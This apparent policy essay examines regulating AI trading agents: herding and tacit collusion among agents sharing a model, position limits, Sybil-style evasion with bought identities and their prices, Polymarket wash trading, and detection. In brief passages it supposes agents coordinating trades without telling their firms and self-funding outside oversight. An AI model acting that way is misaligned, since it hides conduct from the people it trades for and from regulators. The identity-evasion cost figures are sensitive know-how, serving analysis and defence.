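Even accurate position reports show only what traders held at the close, but the limits apply all day. If an agent exceeded a limit at noon and sold the excess by three o'clock, the violation might appear only in the trade records, which the CFTC would have to piece together afterwards. Usually, only the trader or vendor can keep a running total across brokers.

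## Coordination without agreement: same models, same trades

Regulation 150.4 adds accounts together when one trader controls or owns them, or when several traders have an agreement. AI agents can trade alike without any of these links. If thousands of unconnected customers use the same model, and it responds to the same news with the same trade, their orders can affect the market like one very large order.

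### Three explanations for the same pattern

Suppose five trading firms each sell 1,000 wheat contracts after a forecast of a good harvest. The trade records look the same in each of these cases:

- **Herding:** all five react to the forecast in the same way, and each would have sold 1,000 contracts whatever the others did.
- **Tacit collusion:** each firm could make more today by selling 3,000, but its software has learned that everyone earns less when they all trade that hard.
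- **Explicit coordination:** the firms' agents exchange messages and settle on 1,000 each.

Regulation 150.4 applies to express and implied agreements, so explicit coordination is the only kind it clearly covers. Even when agents coordinate explicitly, they might do so without telling their firms. A court could still hold the firms to the agreement, since an agent's orders bind the firm it trades for, but the question appears to be untested.

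Herding involves no agreement. Tacit collusion comes closer to one, because each firm's restraint depends on the others', but there may be no evidence of a common plan. Antitrust law has the same gap. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) point out in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that it relies on evidence of communication or shared intent.

Economists often define herding more narrowly. Lee (2026) uses the word for traders who ignore their own information to follow the market. Ten thousand copies of an agent can make the same trade without herding in this sense.

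### Traders that learn restraint

Dou and colleagues tested whether trading programs can learn to collude on their own. The programs used Q-learning, not language models. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how profitable each one is.

In every round of the simulation, a new asset goes on sale, and a few informed traders know its true value. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and a third group responds to the price but ignores news. A market maker sees the total orders and sets the price. The informed traders profit from the gap between price and value, but their own orders narrow it. A cartel of informed traders would therefore place smaller orders to preserve the gap.

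After each round, a program updates its estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the weight on new experience and ρ is the weight on future profit. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks at random, but less often over time.

The programs earned more than they would have under competition, although they never communicated. Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms that explain this, which operate in different markets.

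When there is little noise and many investors ignore the news, the last price shows whether somebody traded aggressively. The programs learn to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. If one program trades aggressively, all of them then do the same, which works as a punishment. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

When there is a lot of noise, the programs collude through what the researchers call "artificial stupidity", in which only the errors that discourage hard trading tend to last. Suppose α is 0.1, and a program values hard trading at 10 and gentle trading at 6. Leaving future profits aside, an unlucky loss of 50 cuts the estimate for hard trading to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The program switches to gentle trading and may never correct the low estimate. A lucky profit of 70 would raise the estimate to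 16, but the program would then keep trading hard and soon correct the error.

Both mechanisms made the simulated market less liquid and its prices less accurate. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper rules out any agreement or intent. This is a fair point about the law, and some economists would also not call the second mechanism collusion because it involves no punishment. But other traders get worse prices whether or not the term applies.

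Position limits are a poor remedy for this harm. The programs profit by trading less than they would if they were competing, so each could stay well under its limit.

The result also applies more to professional firms than to retail customers. The programs traded against the same few rivals repeatedly, and collusion weakened as the number of informed traders grew. A customer's language-model agent trades against many others and normally doesn't retrain itself after each trade. Reinforcement learning is already in use on exchanges, though. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on it.

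### How alike language models trade

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest record of one model trading real money. Over three weeks in February and March 2026, 3,505 customer-funded accounts traded twelve memecoins, tokens with little purpose beyond speculation. Every agent ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. The average overlap between two portfolios, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.30 to 0.47 over the three weeks.

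These agents had only twelve tokens to choose from and shared the software around the model, so the model may not be the main cause. In a later system from the same laboratory, agents saw a list of the three tokens that had risen most. They picked the third-ranked token 1.75 times as often as would be expected from the fourth, which was not on the list. The agents in the memecoin experiment also did not all trade in one direction, as about 93 per cent of their trades took place in five-minute periods with both buying and selling.

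Different models can also make the same calls. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed stocks from February to November. When all three models made a call on a stock, all three calls were "buy" 97 per cent of the time in calm markets and 96 per cent of the time after a fall. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, where 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. By Zhang's formula, 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.96), the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent opinions.

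That figure probably overstates how similarly the models would trade. Zhang left out days when any of the three gave a "hold" call. Overall, 27 per cent of DeepSeek's calls were "sell", compared with 2 per cent of Claude's. When all three calls are "buy", they are necessarily right or wrong together.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, ran a more controlled test. They gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain. The remaining parts were more alike in pairs of more capable models. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would be. If the finding holds up, persuading customers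 to use different AI companies would help less than one might expect.

Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. When Ross and colleagues filled a simulated market with copies of one model, prices followed the true value more closely than in a market of random traders. But when every agent also read false commentary that the asset was overvalued, pricing errors were five to seven times those of the random market.

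In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) showed three models a fake headline about a regulatory investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and OpenAI's model sold in 77 per cent of cases, nearly always the whole position. They then simulated a market with 400 agents that followed these responses. The headline caused the price to fall by at least 5 per cent in every run, including runs that mixed the three models.

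Mixing agents built on different models helped more when something other than the agents started the crash. A crash that would have lowered the price by 9.2 per cent without agents lowered it by 17.3 per cent with 400 DeepSeek agents, but by 12.8 per cent with a mixture of models. The models responded differently to falling prices, and OpenAI's did not sell just because the price fell.

The simulated market was about as deep as that of a thinly traded stock. Each agent held $30,000 of shares, so 400 of them held $12 million. About 7,000 agentic accounts of Robinhood's average size would hold as much if they were all invested entirely in a single stock. This seems unlikely for Ford but possible for a small company that becomes popular online.

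### Evidence that agents differ

Adoni reports that in recent public contests with real money, leading models made "wildly different decisions" even on the same instructions, and most lost money. Even a single model may make different trades in the same situation. Barton and colleagues replayed the same market situations three times and found that Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35 per cent of cases. Two Qwen models did so in 90 to 95 per cent.

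Language models also seem less prone than people to herding in the narrow sense of following the crowd. Hansen and Lee (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2025) repeated classic herding experiments with AI agents and found that they herded less than the human participants had. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, 2025) found that models priced an asset close to its true value in a type of experiment known for producing bubbles among human traders.

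These results conflict with the others less than they seem to. An agent that ignores the crowd and works from the facts will still agree with other agents that have the same facts. Agents that make varied choices on an ordinary day may still react alike to an alarming headline. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) reports an intermediate result from a game in which the side with fewer players wins, so copying others is a disadvantage. The correlation between the choices of the most advanced models was still 0.22 to 0.25, compared with almost zero among the other agents.

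Nobody yet has a good measure of how similarly AI agents trade across live markets as a whole. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that had applied standard herding measures to live agent trading or recorded coordination between agents at different firms.

### How many customers use the same model

Nine of the ten brokers and platforms in Adoni's August 2026 count allow Claude, but the count measures availability rather than use. A customer may choose ChatGPT at a broker that also allows Claude, and two Claude users may run different versions under very different instructions. Still, the count shows that using several brokers does little to diversify the models behind the trades.

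People who place their own orders can also trade alike when they consult the same model. According to an Interactive Brokers article, Xiaoxue He used unexpected ChatGPT outages to study retail trading in a 2026 preprint, and argues that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs and trades more alike. If so, rules for agents would miss part of the problem, because brokers have no record of which customers asked a chatbot before trading.

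### What the Bank of England has said

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), her speech at the European Central Bank's Sintra forum on 30 June 2026, that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She said that agents that respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", especially if their objectives drift from the original ones.

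Breeden also said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. Human review is also weak against herding, because ten thousand customers could each approve a sensible-looking sale without knowing about the others.

In the speech, Breeden raised market-wide guardrails as a question for research, not as a proposal. These would resemble circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move, or kill switches, which shut it off. Breeden also asked whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. The Bank is studying such questions with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will place language-model portfolio managers in a simulated market so central banks can observe them.

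Wang and Saxena's simulation gives a reason to doubt that existing circuit breakers are enough. American exchanges pause a stock when its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. In 300 runs with the fake headline, the pause never triggered, because the agents sold over about four minutes and the average fell along with the price. A control on the agents' side, which froze their new orders for ten minutes after a sudden drop without waiting for the model's output, cut the average fall from about 9.6 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

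The action a control triggers also matters. Automatic stop-loss orders, which sell once a loss reaches a set size, made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks because each wave of sales triggered the next.

Market-wide controls also need someone to operate them. Adrian (2026), writing in the same forum, warned that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in fragmented or less liquid markets. Decentralised exchanges seem to be an extreme case.

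### Ten thousand customers and one model

Suppose a futures market has open interest of 1.2 million contracts, which gives a position limit of 33,750 under the federal formula. Ten thousand unconnected customers run agents on the same model, and each customer is long 40 contracts. Together they hold 400,000 contracts, a third of the open interest and almost twelve times the limit.

None of the traders whose AI agents use the same model has broken the position limit, because the traders have no agreement and no common owner, and the AI company only supplies the model. Each trader's position is also too small for a broker to report.

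Retail customers are unlikely to build such a position in corn, where 40 contracts cover about $800,000 worth of grain. They could do so more easily in event contracts. If a market has three million contracts outstanding at 10 cents each, ten thousand customers could hold a third of them by spending $10 each.

How much the group resembles one trader depends on the correlation between its members' trades. If that correlation is ρ and there are N customers with equally variable trades, the typical swing in their combined trading, as a share of the swing from one trader of the same total size, is √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N). This follows from the formula Ross and colleagues use. For ten thousand customers it gives:

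| Correlation between customers' trades | Combined swing, compared with one large trader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.22, the low end in *Crowded at the Frontier* | 47% |
| 0.48, roughly what Ross and colleagues' figures imply | 69% |
| 1 | 100% |

The two middle values are only illustrations, since they come from a game and a set of hypothetical scenarios. But they show that customers don't have to act identically to move the market as a group. At a correlation of 0.22, most pairs of agents would often disagree, but the group would still move the market almost half as much as a single giant trader.

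### Should their positions count as one?

The argument for aggregating positions by model is that orders affect prices regardless of the reasons behind them. If a vendor directed the same ten thousand accounts, the law would add their positions together. It seems odd not to do so when customers write their own instructions, since their trades put the same pressure on sellers.

But the position limit mainly guards against corners, and this group would struggle to carry one out. With ten thousand owners, anyone who sells a little early gets a very good price, so the group would tend to break up. Copies of one model might all decide to hold out, but in Dou and colleagues' experiments collusion became harder as traders were added. The more realistic danger is that everyone sells at once, and the evidence that position limits prevent sudden price moves is weak.

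Nobody could sensibly enforce the limit either. To get back under 33,750, the average customer would have to cut their position from 40 contracts to about three. Violations don't require intent, so a customer could break the rule because an unrelated customer bought wheat. Forcing everyone to sell at once might also cause the crash the rule was meant to prevent.

The AI company could perhaps instruct its model to stop buying. But it would then be deciding the trades in ten thousand accounts, which would put them under common control for the first time.

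It is also hard to say what counts as the same model, because two versions of one model may behave differently and models from two companies may behave alike. Customers near a shared limit could switch to a similar model and keep making the same trades.

Funds that follow the same index buy and sell the same shares at about the same time, and the law does not treat their separate managers as one trader for that reason. An index follows published rules and changes slowly, whereas nobody knows in advance how a model will react to a headline. That difference is a good reason to want more information about models and faster emergency controls, but it doesn't show that unrelated users of the same model are one trader.

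### Reporting by model

A weaker alternative is to report concentration without limiting it. As steps toward this, Ross and colleagues suggest audits of how similarly whole populations of models behave and rules on disclosing which model is in use. In trading, brokers could do most of the reporting, since they usually know which assistant a customer has connected.

In the futures example, the customers might be spread evenly over ten brokers. Each broker would add up the positions of its 1,000 customers on that model and report 40,000 contracts, without naming anyone. The regulator would add the ten reports to get 400,000. Reports should show long and short positions separately, because a model whose users are evenly split poses much less risk than one whose users are all long. They should also give the model's version, so that the regulator can see how many accounts an update might affect.

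The AI company may be able to see orders across several brokers, because its model writes them. But making the company responsible for reporting would require it to collect customers' financial data for a new purpose. Lawmakers are already uneasy about this. In their June letter to the SEC, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster, they asked which rules govern AI developers' use of investors' portfolio information.

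A regulator that found a high concentration of agents using one model could test the model on false headlines, ask the exchange to review margins, or check that brokers can freeze agents' orders quickly. It could also ask brokers to spread those orders out over time. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, when agents traded on different schedules, a fake headline crashed the market in 13 per cent of runs with 400 agents, but in 97 per cent with 600.

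The totals should probably stay confidential, at least for a while. Anyone who knew that users of one model held a third of a market could bet on a fall and then publish a story designed to make that model sell.

Customers would have little reason to hide which model they use if reporting it did not limit their positions, which is an advantage over aggregation. Coverage would still be incomplete. A broker can record that Claude is connected, but a trader who runs a downloadable model at home may look like any other user of the broker's API, and a self-custodied wallet has no broker to file the report.

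## Many cheap agents: false identities and what they cost

Unrelated customers who use the same model can trade like one person. A dishonest trader can do the reverse by spreading one position over accounts that seem to belong to many people. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many to defeat a rule that applies per person.

### Douceur's result

John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, introduced the term in a 2002 paper about networks of computers with no central operator. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several computers so that one faulty computer can't destroy it. If one computer can pose as several, all the copies may end up on that computer.

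Douceur asked how a participant who can only exchange messages with others could tell whether two identities belong to different actors. A trusted authority could certify each identity. Without one, the participant can only test the resources behind the identities, for example by sending each one a puzzle that takes most of an ordinary computer's power to solve in time.

Such tests are weak because an actor with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests take place at different times, the actor can pass as any number of participants, because one machine can solve the puzzles one after another. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones doesn't help much, since enough false identities can vouch for more. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about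 how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

Brokers have a trusted authority of sorts, because KYC rests on passports and other government records. A decentralised exchange that checks only signatures has none, and creating a wallet takes far less effort than solving a puzzle. But even a perfect authority can't stop people from lending their identities to others.

### What agents change

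Running many accounts takes labour. If a person needs ten minutes a day for each account, 200 accounts take about 33 hours a day, or full-time work for four people. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $20,000 a month. An agent can do this work for the price of the computing. Ordinary scripts can too, but a programmer has to adapt them to each platform, while a general-purpose agent can follow written instructions and adjust when a website changes.

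Four employees who run 200 accounts under other people's names also know what their employer is doing, and any of them could report it to the regulator. An AI agent doing the same work leaves logs, but it is much less likely to report its employer.

Where KYC applies, 200 accounts run by agents still need 200 names that pass the checks. The trader must also fund the whole position. Agents therefore make the biggest difference where a trader already has the identities and the money but not the staff to run the accounts.

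### What it costs to split a position

A trader who wants a position of size Q under a per-person limit of L needs n = Q ÷ L identities, rounded up. If each one costs c, evasion pays on average when:

gain > n × c + p(n) × penalty

Here p(n) is the chance of detecting a scheme with n identities. The penalty includes giving up the gain.

Suppose a trader wants a $5 million position, the limit is $25,000 per identity, and each false identity costs $100. The trader needs 200 identities, which cost $20,000 in total, or 0.4 per cent of the position. That share is the cost of one identity divided by the limit (c ÷ L), so it stays the same however large the position is. If the trader expects to make $500,000, identities would have to cost $2,500 each for their price alone to cancel out the profit.

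Detection can change the answer even when identities cost much less. Suppose each identity has a small, independent chance d of exposure, and exposing one leads investigators to all the others. The chance that all n identities are exposed is then p(n) = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. The table uses the same 200 identities at $100 each and a penalty of $1 million, half of it the lost gain and half a fine.

| Chance of exposure per identity | Chance that the scheme fails | Expected penalty | Average result for the trader |
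|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | $181,000 | $299,000 profit |
| 0.5% | 63% | $633,000 | $153,000 loss |
| 1% | 87% | $866,000 | $386,000 loss |

The trader breaks even when each identity has about a 1 in 300 chance of being caught. Catching accounts at that rate would deter this trader as much as a 25-fold rise in the price of identities.

Rising detection risk also limits how far a scheme can grow. With d at 0.2 per cent, a gain fixed at a tenth of the position and a fine fixed at $500,000, a scheme with 200 identities earns about $150,000 on average, while one with 800 loses about $76,000.

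The expected penalty for using false identities depends on whether the accounts can be linked. If exposing one account reveals nothing about the rest, the trader loses only that account. On an anonymous exchange there may also be nobody to fine, so the expected penalty can be close to zero.

### What false identities sell for

The cheapest checks only confirm a phone number. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, passing one cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. The researchers attribute Japan's high price to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. These prices are for text-message checks at all kinds of online platforms, so they are weak evidence of what an account that requires KYC would cost.

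Verified financial accounts cost much more. Protos' *Verified Kraken and Binance accounts going cheap on the dark web* lists asking prices from a 2023 index. In 2022, the security company CertiK examined more than 20 underground markets where people hire "KYC actors" to pass identity checks for them. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Web fraud enters a new age* that complete synthetic identities were on sale from $200. A synthetic identity typically mixes real and invented details.

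The table applies these prices to the $5 million position.

| What the trader buys | Asking price | Price of 200 | Share of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person to pass an undemanding check (2022) | From $8 | $1,600 | 0.03% |
| A synthetic identity (2026) | From $200 | $40,000 | 0.8% |
| A verified Binance account (2023) | $410 | $82,000 | 1.6% |
| A verified Kraken account (2023) | $1,170 | $234,000 | 4.7% |
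| An account at the German bank N26 (2023) | $2,650 | $530,000 | 10.6% |

Only the bank accounts would cost more than the $500,000 gain. The crypto accounts would reduce the profit considerably, but most of it would remain if nobody detected the scheme.

The true costs are probably higher. Sellers may cheat their customers, firms close suspicious accounts, and an order for 200 accounts could exhaust the supply. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked only 21 per cent of the time, though another's worked over 90 per cent. If a quarter of the $200 identities passed a broker's checks, each usable one would cost $800.

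The size of this trade is hard to estimate. CertiK found advertisements for crypto KYC services on only 4 per cent of 300 dark-web markets, but it also found sales on Telegram and Discord. Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts fraud at 22.49 per cent of crypto verifications in the first half of 2026. Shufti sells identity checks, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure, and a share of verifications is a poor guide to how many false accounts open.

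AI has made forged documents easier to produce. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) describes OnlyFake as a website that let anyone generate realistic fake IDs with AI. Yuriy Nazarenko, who ran the site, pleaded guilty in February 2026 to selling more than 10,000 digital fake documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*. Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs* reports that Nazarenko began by selling passports for $15 each and that the site took in $1.2 million.

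Opening a verified account can take more than a picture of a passport, since a broker may also check a credit agency's records or ask for a live video. These extra checks probably explain much of the price difference between a $15 document and a $1,170 Kraken account. Cheap forgeries are the biggest problem for firms that check little beyond an uploaded photograph.

### Single-use wallets on Polymarket

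Where know-your-customer (KYC) rules don't apply, people already use false identities in very large numbers. The best evidence comes from Polymarket, an event-contract exchange that settles trades on a blockchain. Its traders pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to stay worth one dollar. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, Polymarket did not verify its users' identities, so one person could easily trade through many wallets.

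In *The Ghosts of Polymarket*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined about two million trades that Polymarket matched in the year to 15 August 2026 but that failed before settlement. They attributed 994,196 of the failures to traders who deliberately cancelled, usually to avoid a loss. Those traders would have lost a total of $103.7 million if the orders had settled.

The cancellations came from 47,441 addresses, 65.3 per cent of which appeared in only one failed trade. A single funder supplied 24,539 new wallets in five days, more than three a minute. Polymarket blocked abusive accounts, but this had little effect on people who used a wallet once and abandoned it.

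Some of the profits were tiny. Polymarket pays traders to post offers, and 1,567 of the attacking addresses collected $13,397.65 of these rewards. One address received about a third of that, and the others averaged less than $6 each. If each identity had cost even $8, most of these addresses would not have covered that cost from rewards alone.

These traders were evading bans, and Shen and colleagues did not study position limits, but a limit per wallet has the same weakness as a ban per wallet. Polymarket later stopped all users from moving money out before settlement, which didn't require identifying them. But the failures continued because the delay between matching and settlement remained.

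### How much of the trading is fake

Wash trading means trading with oneself or an accomplice to make a market look busier than it is. American law prohibits it. A wash trader usually needs at least two identities, so estimates of wash trading also give some idea of how common false identities are. Sirolly and colleagues suggest two reasons for wash trading on Polymarket: the exchange charged no trading fees at the time, and users hoped for an airdrop, a free distribution of new tokens to people who had traded a lot.

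Four estimates for Polymarket give very different impressions:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubach | Wallets that trade with themselves, or pairs that quickly reverse a trade | 28 days to 27 March 2026 | 0.97% of trading in the median market, 22.2% in the highest |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | Buyers who trade mostly with very few others | November 2022 to March 2026 | 17.7% of wallets, 3.9% of money paid |
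| Sirolly and colleagues | Networks of wallets that mostly trade with one another | November 2022 to October 2025 | Nearly 25% of volume |
| Chaos Labs | Busy traders with suspicious buying and selling patterns | Up to October 2024 | About a third of volume in the presidential election market |

Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, explicitly calls the low figure a lower bound. The test detects trades between a wallet and itself, which Polymarket has blocked since April 2023, and trades that two wallets reverse within about four minutes. It does not detect contracts passed around a ring of three wallets.

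Sirolly and colleagues look for the whole ring. Their method gives each wallet a starting score between 0 and 1, based on how consistently it closes its positions before the event is decided. It then updates the scores repeatedly:

new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of the wallet's trading partners

A professional trader who always closes positions may start with a score of 1. If this trader's partners are ordinary users averaging 0.2, the score drops to 0.6 after one round. A wash trader whose partners all score 1 stays at 1. The method flags a trade when both wallets end up with very high scores. It flagged 14 per cent of the 1.26 million wallets, some in clusters of tens of thousands.

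The same researchers also ran a narrower test, counting only pairs of wallets that opened and closed positions against each other within three minutes. These trades made up 7.5 per cent of volume. The choice of method therefore changes the estimate roughly threefold, which helps explain the gap.

Much of the rest probably comes from how the studies average their results and which periods they cover. Dubach reports the median market, so a few markets full of wash trading hardly affect the result, though they can add a great deal to a total for the whole exchange. Sirolly and colleagues estimate that wash trading fell from nearly 60 per cent of weekly volume in December 2024 to less than 5 per cent by May 2025, then rose to about 20 per cent that October.

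For 2024 and 2025, the higher estimate is probably closer to the truth, because anyone who wash trades on a large scale has good reason to use more than two wallets. But the estimate can't be checked, because nobody has a list of who owned the wallets. At the strictest threshold reported, the share falls to 18 per cent.

The other two estimates are rougher. The analysis by Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, covered a period of intense interest in the election (Fortune, 2024). In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) wanted only to remove suspicious purchases from their data. Their test flags any buyer whose trades are heavily concentrated among a few partners, including a newcomer who has traded just once. This may be why they flagged so many wallets that spent so little.

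There is similar evidence from other markets. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (Mongardini and Mei, 2025) reports signs of artificial growth, such as wash trading, in 82.6 per cent of 707 meme coins whose prices had more than doubled. The share among all meme coins could be quite different.

### Scripts or AI agents?

None of these studies shows whether an AI agent was running a wallet. A blockchain records the trade and the signature, and a ten-line script can produce the same record as a language model can. The peak on Polymarket came more than a year before retail brokers began connecting agents, so ordinary software was enough to run false accounts in bulk. Shen and colleagues mention AI agents as possible victims, because an agent might act on a trade that later fails.

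AI agents may therefore add little on exchanges where wallets are free and the work is repetitive. They could add more at brokers, where someone has to use different websites and answer questions about each account. No one has measured this well yet.

### Linking the accounts

Investigators can try to link accounts by their source of money or their behavior. Shared funding is often the stronger clue, as the funder with 24,539 wallets shows. But most of the attackers' money on Polymarket came from exchanges, where the public trail ends, so tracing it further requires the exchanges' records.

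In *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026) tested a method that compares wallets by their behaviour. They turned each wallet's history into a string of symbols for the timing and type of its transactions, then compressed the strings in pairs, as a computer zips a file. Two histories with the same patterns take up less space when compressed together than two unrelated ones.

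The tests mixed 300 known Sybil wallets with 300 ordinary wallets and 300 trading bots. About 75 per cent of the ten wallets most similar to a Sybil wallet were also Sybils, compared with a third by chance. The ten included at least one other Sybil in 93 per cent of cases, but this fell to 78 per cent when the researchers compared later behaviour with earlier behaviour, so the method becomes less reliable as habits change. All the data come from before mid-May 2022.

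The error rate would be higher in a market with fewer Sybils. If they made up 14 per cent of wallets, the share that Sirolly and colleagues flagged on Polymarket, the same method would correctly identify only half of the ten nearest wallets. This assumes that the method separates Sybils from other wallets equally well in that market, which nobody has tested.

AI agents could make these errors more common or less common. An agent can vary its behaviour from one account to the next, which would hide common control. Unrelated people who use the same model may also look as if they are working together. A program that searched for similar behaviour could easily mistake the customers in Barton and colleagues' memecoin experiment for one trader.

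Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, had a similar problem on pump.fun, a website for launching tokens. Grouping wallets only by whether they had bought the same tokens early produced one giant cluster. A more careful method, which also used shared funding and transfers, found 23,710 groups in about 88 hours, but Gafarov does not claim that the wallets in a group have the same owner.

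Wrongly linking a trader's account to others does more harm under a position limit than in an airdrop. An innocent airdrop user loses some free tokens, but an exchange enforcing a position limit might order an innocent trader to sell because of what strangers hold. Exchanges should probably treat a cluster of linked accounts as a reason to ask for more identification, and only force sales once they have better evidence of common control.

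### Deposits and fees

An exchange could require a deposit for each account, which the owner would lose if the account turned out to be false. With a deposit of $500, the trader with 200 accounts would have to set aside $100,000. At 5 per cent interest, that would cost the trader only about $420 a month in lost interest if nobody found the accounts. Deposits therefore work mainly by increasing the penalty for being caught, so they still depend on detection.

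Deposits are also hard on honest people with little money. A $500 deposit would tie up 29 per cent of a $1,700 account, roughly the average at Robinhood. Douceur's objection applies too, because a deposit shows only that somebody has money, and one rich trader can easily have as much money as 200 ordinary customers.

Trading fees discourage wash trading because a wash trader pays them on every round. Unlike an open-interest cap, they do very little against splitting a position across accounts. A fee of 0.1 per cent on $5 million is $5,000 whether the trader uses one account or 200.

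### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. In the general design that Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024, holders can prove to a website that they have a credential without giving their name, and they appear under a different pseudonym on each site. The World project, which Sam Altman co-founded, already issues something similar after scanning a person's irises.

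This is a more private form of Douceur's trusted authority. If a trader opened five accounts at one exchange, the exchange would see the same pseudonym five times and could add up the positions without knowing the trader's name. A separate delegation credential specifies what an agent may do for its principal.

As with an agent's keys, using a different pseudonym at each exchange protects privacy but hides the trader's total position across exchanges. Similarly, a person with credentials from three issuers could count as three people. Many large traders are also companies, which iris scans can't identify.

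Renting is harder to prevent, because a rented identity belongs to a real person and the credential is genuine. If people will take an identity check for $8, some would presumably also sell the use of a personhood credential. An exchange could require a face scan every month, which would make the trader pay repeatedly. It would also inconvenience honest customers, especially those who use an agent to avoid having to be present.

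A trader who uses rented people to open brokerage accounts also risks losing the money in them. Each account is legally in somebody else's name, and that person may keep the money. If 2 per cent of 200 people did so, the trader would lose four accounts of $25,000 each. That total of $100,000 is five times what the identities cost in the original example. Each of the 200 could also report the scheme, and the reward could be far more than $8. In the United States, the CFTC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

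On an anonymous exchange, the trader can open the account with a rented credential and keep the wallet's secret key. The person who rented out the credential then can't take the money, and may never learn what the account was for.

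## The off-ramp: can payment points enforce the rules

A trader who uses 200 false identities on an anonymous exchange may never deal with a broker or pay a fine. But the exchange pays out in digital tokens, and the trader usually needs bank money to pay rent and taxes. Services called off-ramps turn tokens into bank money, and on-ramps do the reverse. If off-ramps refused to pay out gains from illegal trading, traders would have less reason to break the rules, even on exchanges that don't check identities.

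Off-ramps matter mainly for agents that trade from self-custodied wallets. When an agent trades through a broker, the broker has already identified the customer and normally pays out to the customer's own bank account, so another check at payout would add little.

### Four places to intervene

| Place | Information available | Possible action |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | The account holder's name and who paid in, but not the trades behind a payment | Refuse the payment, report it, close the account |
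| Exchanges that hold customers' tokens | The customer's name and the wallet the tokens came from | Hold the tokens, refuse to convert them, report the customer |
| Stablecoin issuers | Every transfer of the token, but names only for people who buy from or redeem with the issuer | Freeze the tokens in any wallet |
| Card and agent-payment networks | The payment and the seller, and for cards a bank that knows the cardholder | Decline the payment, expel the seller |

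Banks, exchanges and payment networks can act only against people who use their services. But a stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens in the self-custodied wallet of someone it has never dealt with, because it controls the program that records who holds each token.

The argument for relying on these firms has five premises:

1. Traders eventually need bank money.
2. Only a few services provide it on a large scale.
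3. Those services can identify who receives it.
4. They can link the money to a broken trading rule.
5. They will act on what they find.

Small weaknesses in the premises compound. If each of the five premises held for 80 per cent of the money, independently of the others, off-ramps would catch only about a third of it (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Agents that spend without a bank

Most agents have a human principal who will want to spend the profits. But an agent itself doesn't pay rent. It needs computing power and data, and it can already buy some of both with stablecoins. The most widely deployed protocol for such purchases is x402, according to Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* A purchase works like this:

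1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a price feed.
2. The server replies with the web's code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
3. The agent signs a transfer of stablecoins and repeats the request.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.

Suppose an agent earns stablecoins on a decentralised exchange, uses some to pay its running costs and puts the rest into new trades. It could continue indefinitely without using an off-ramp.

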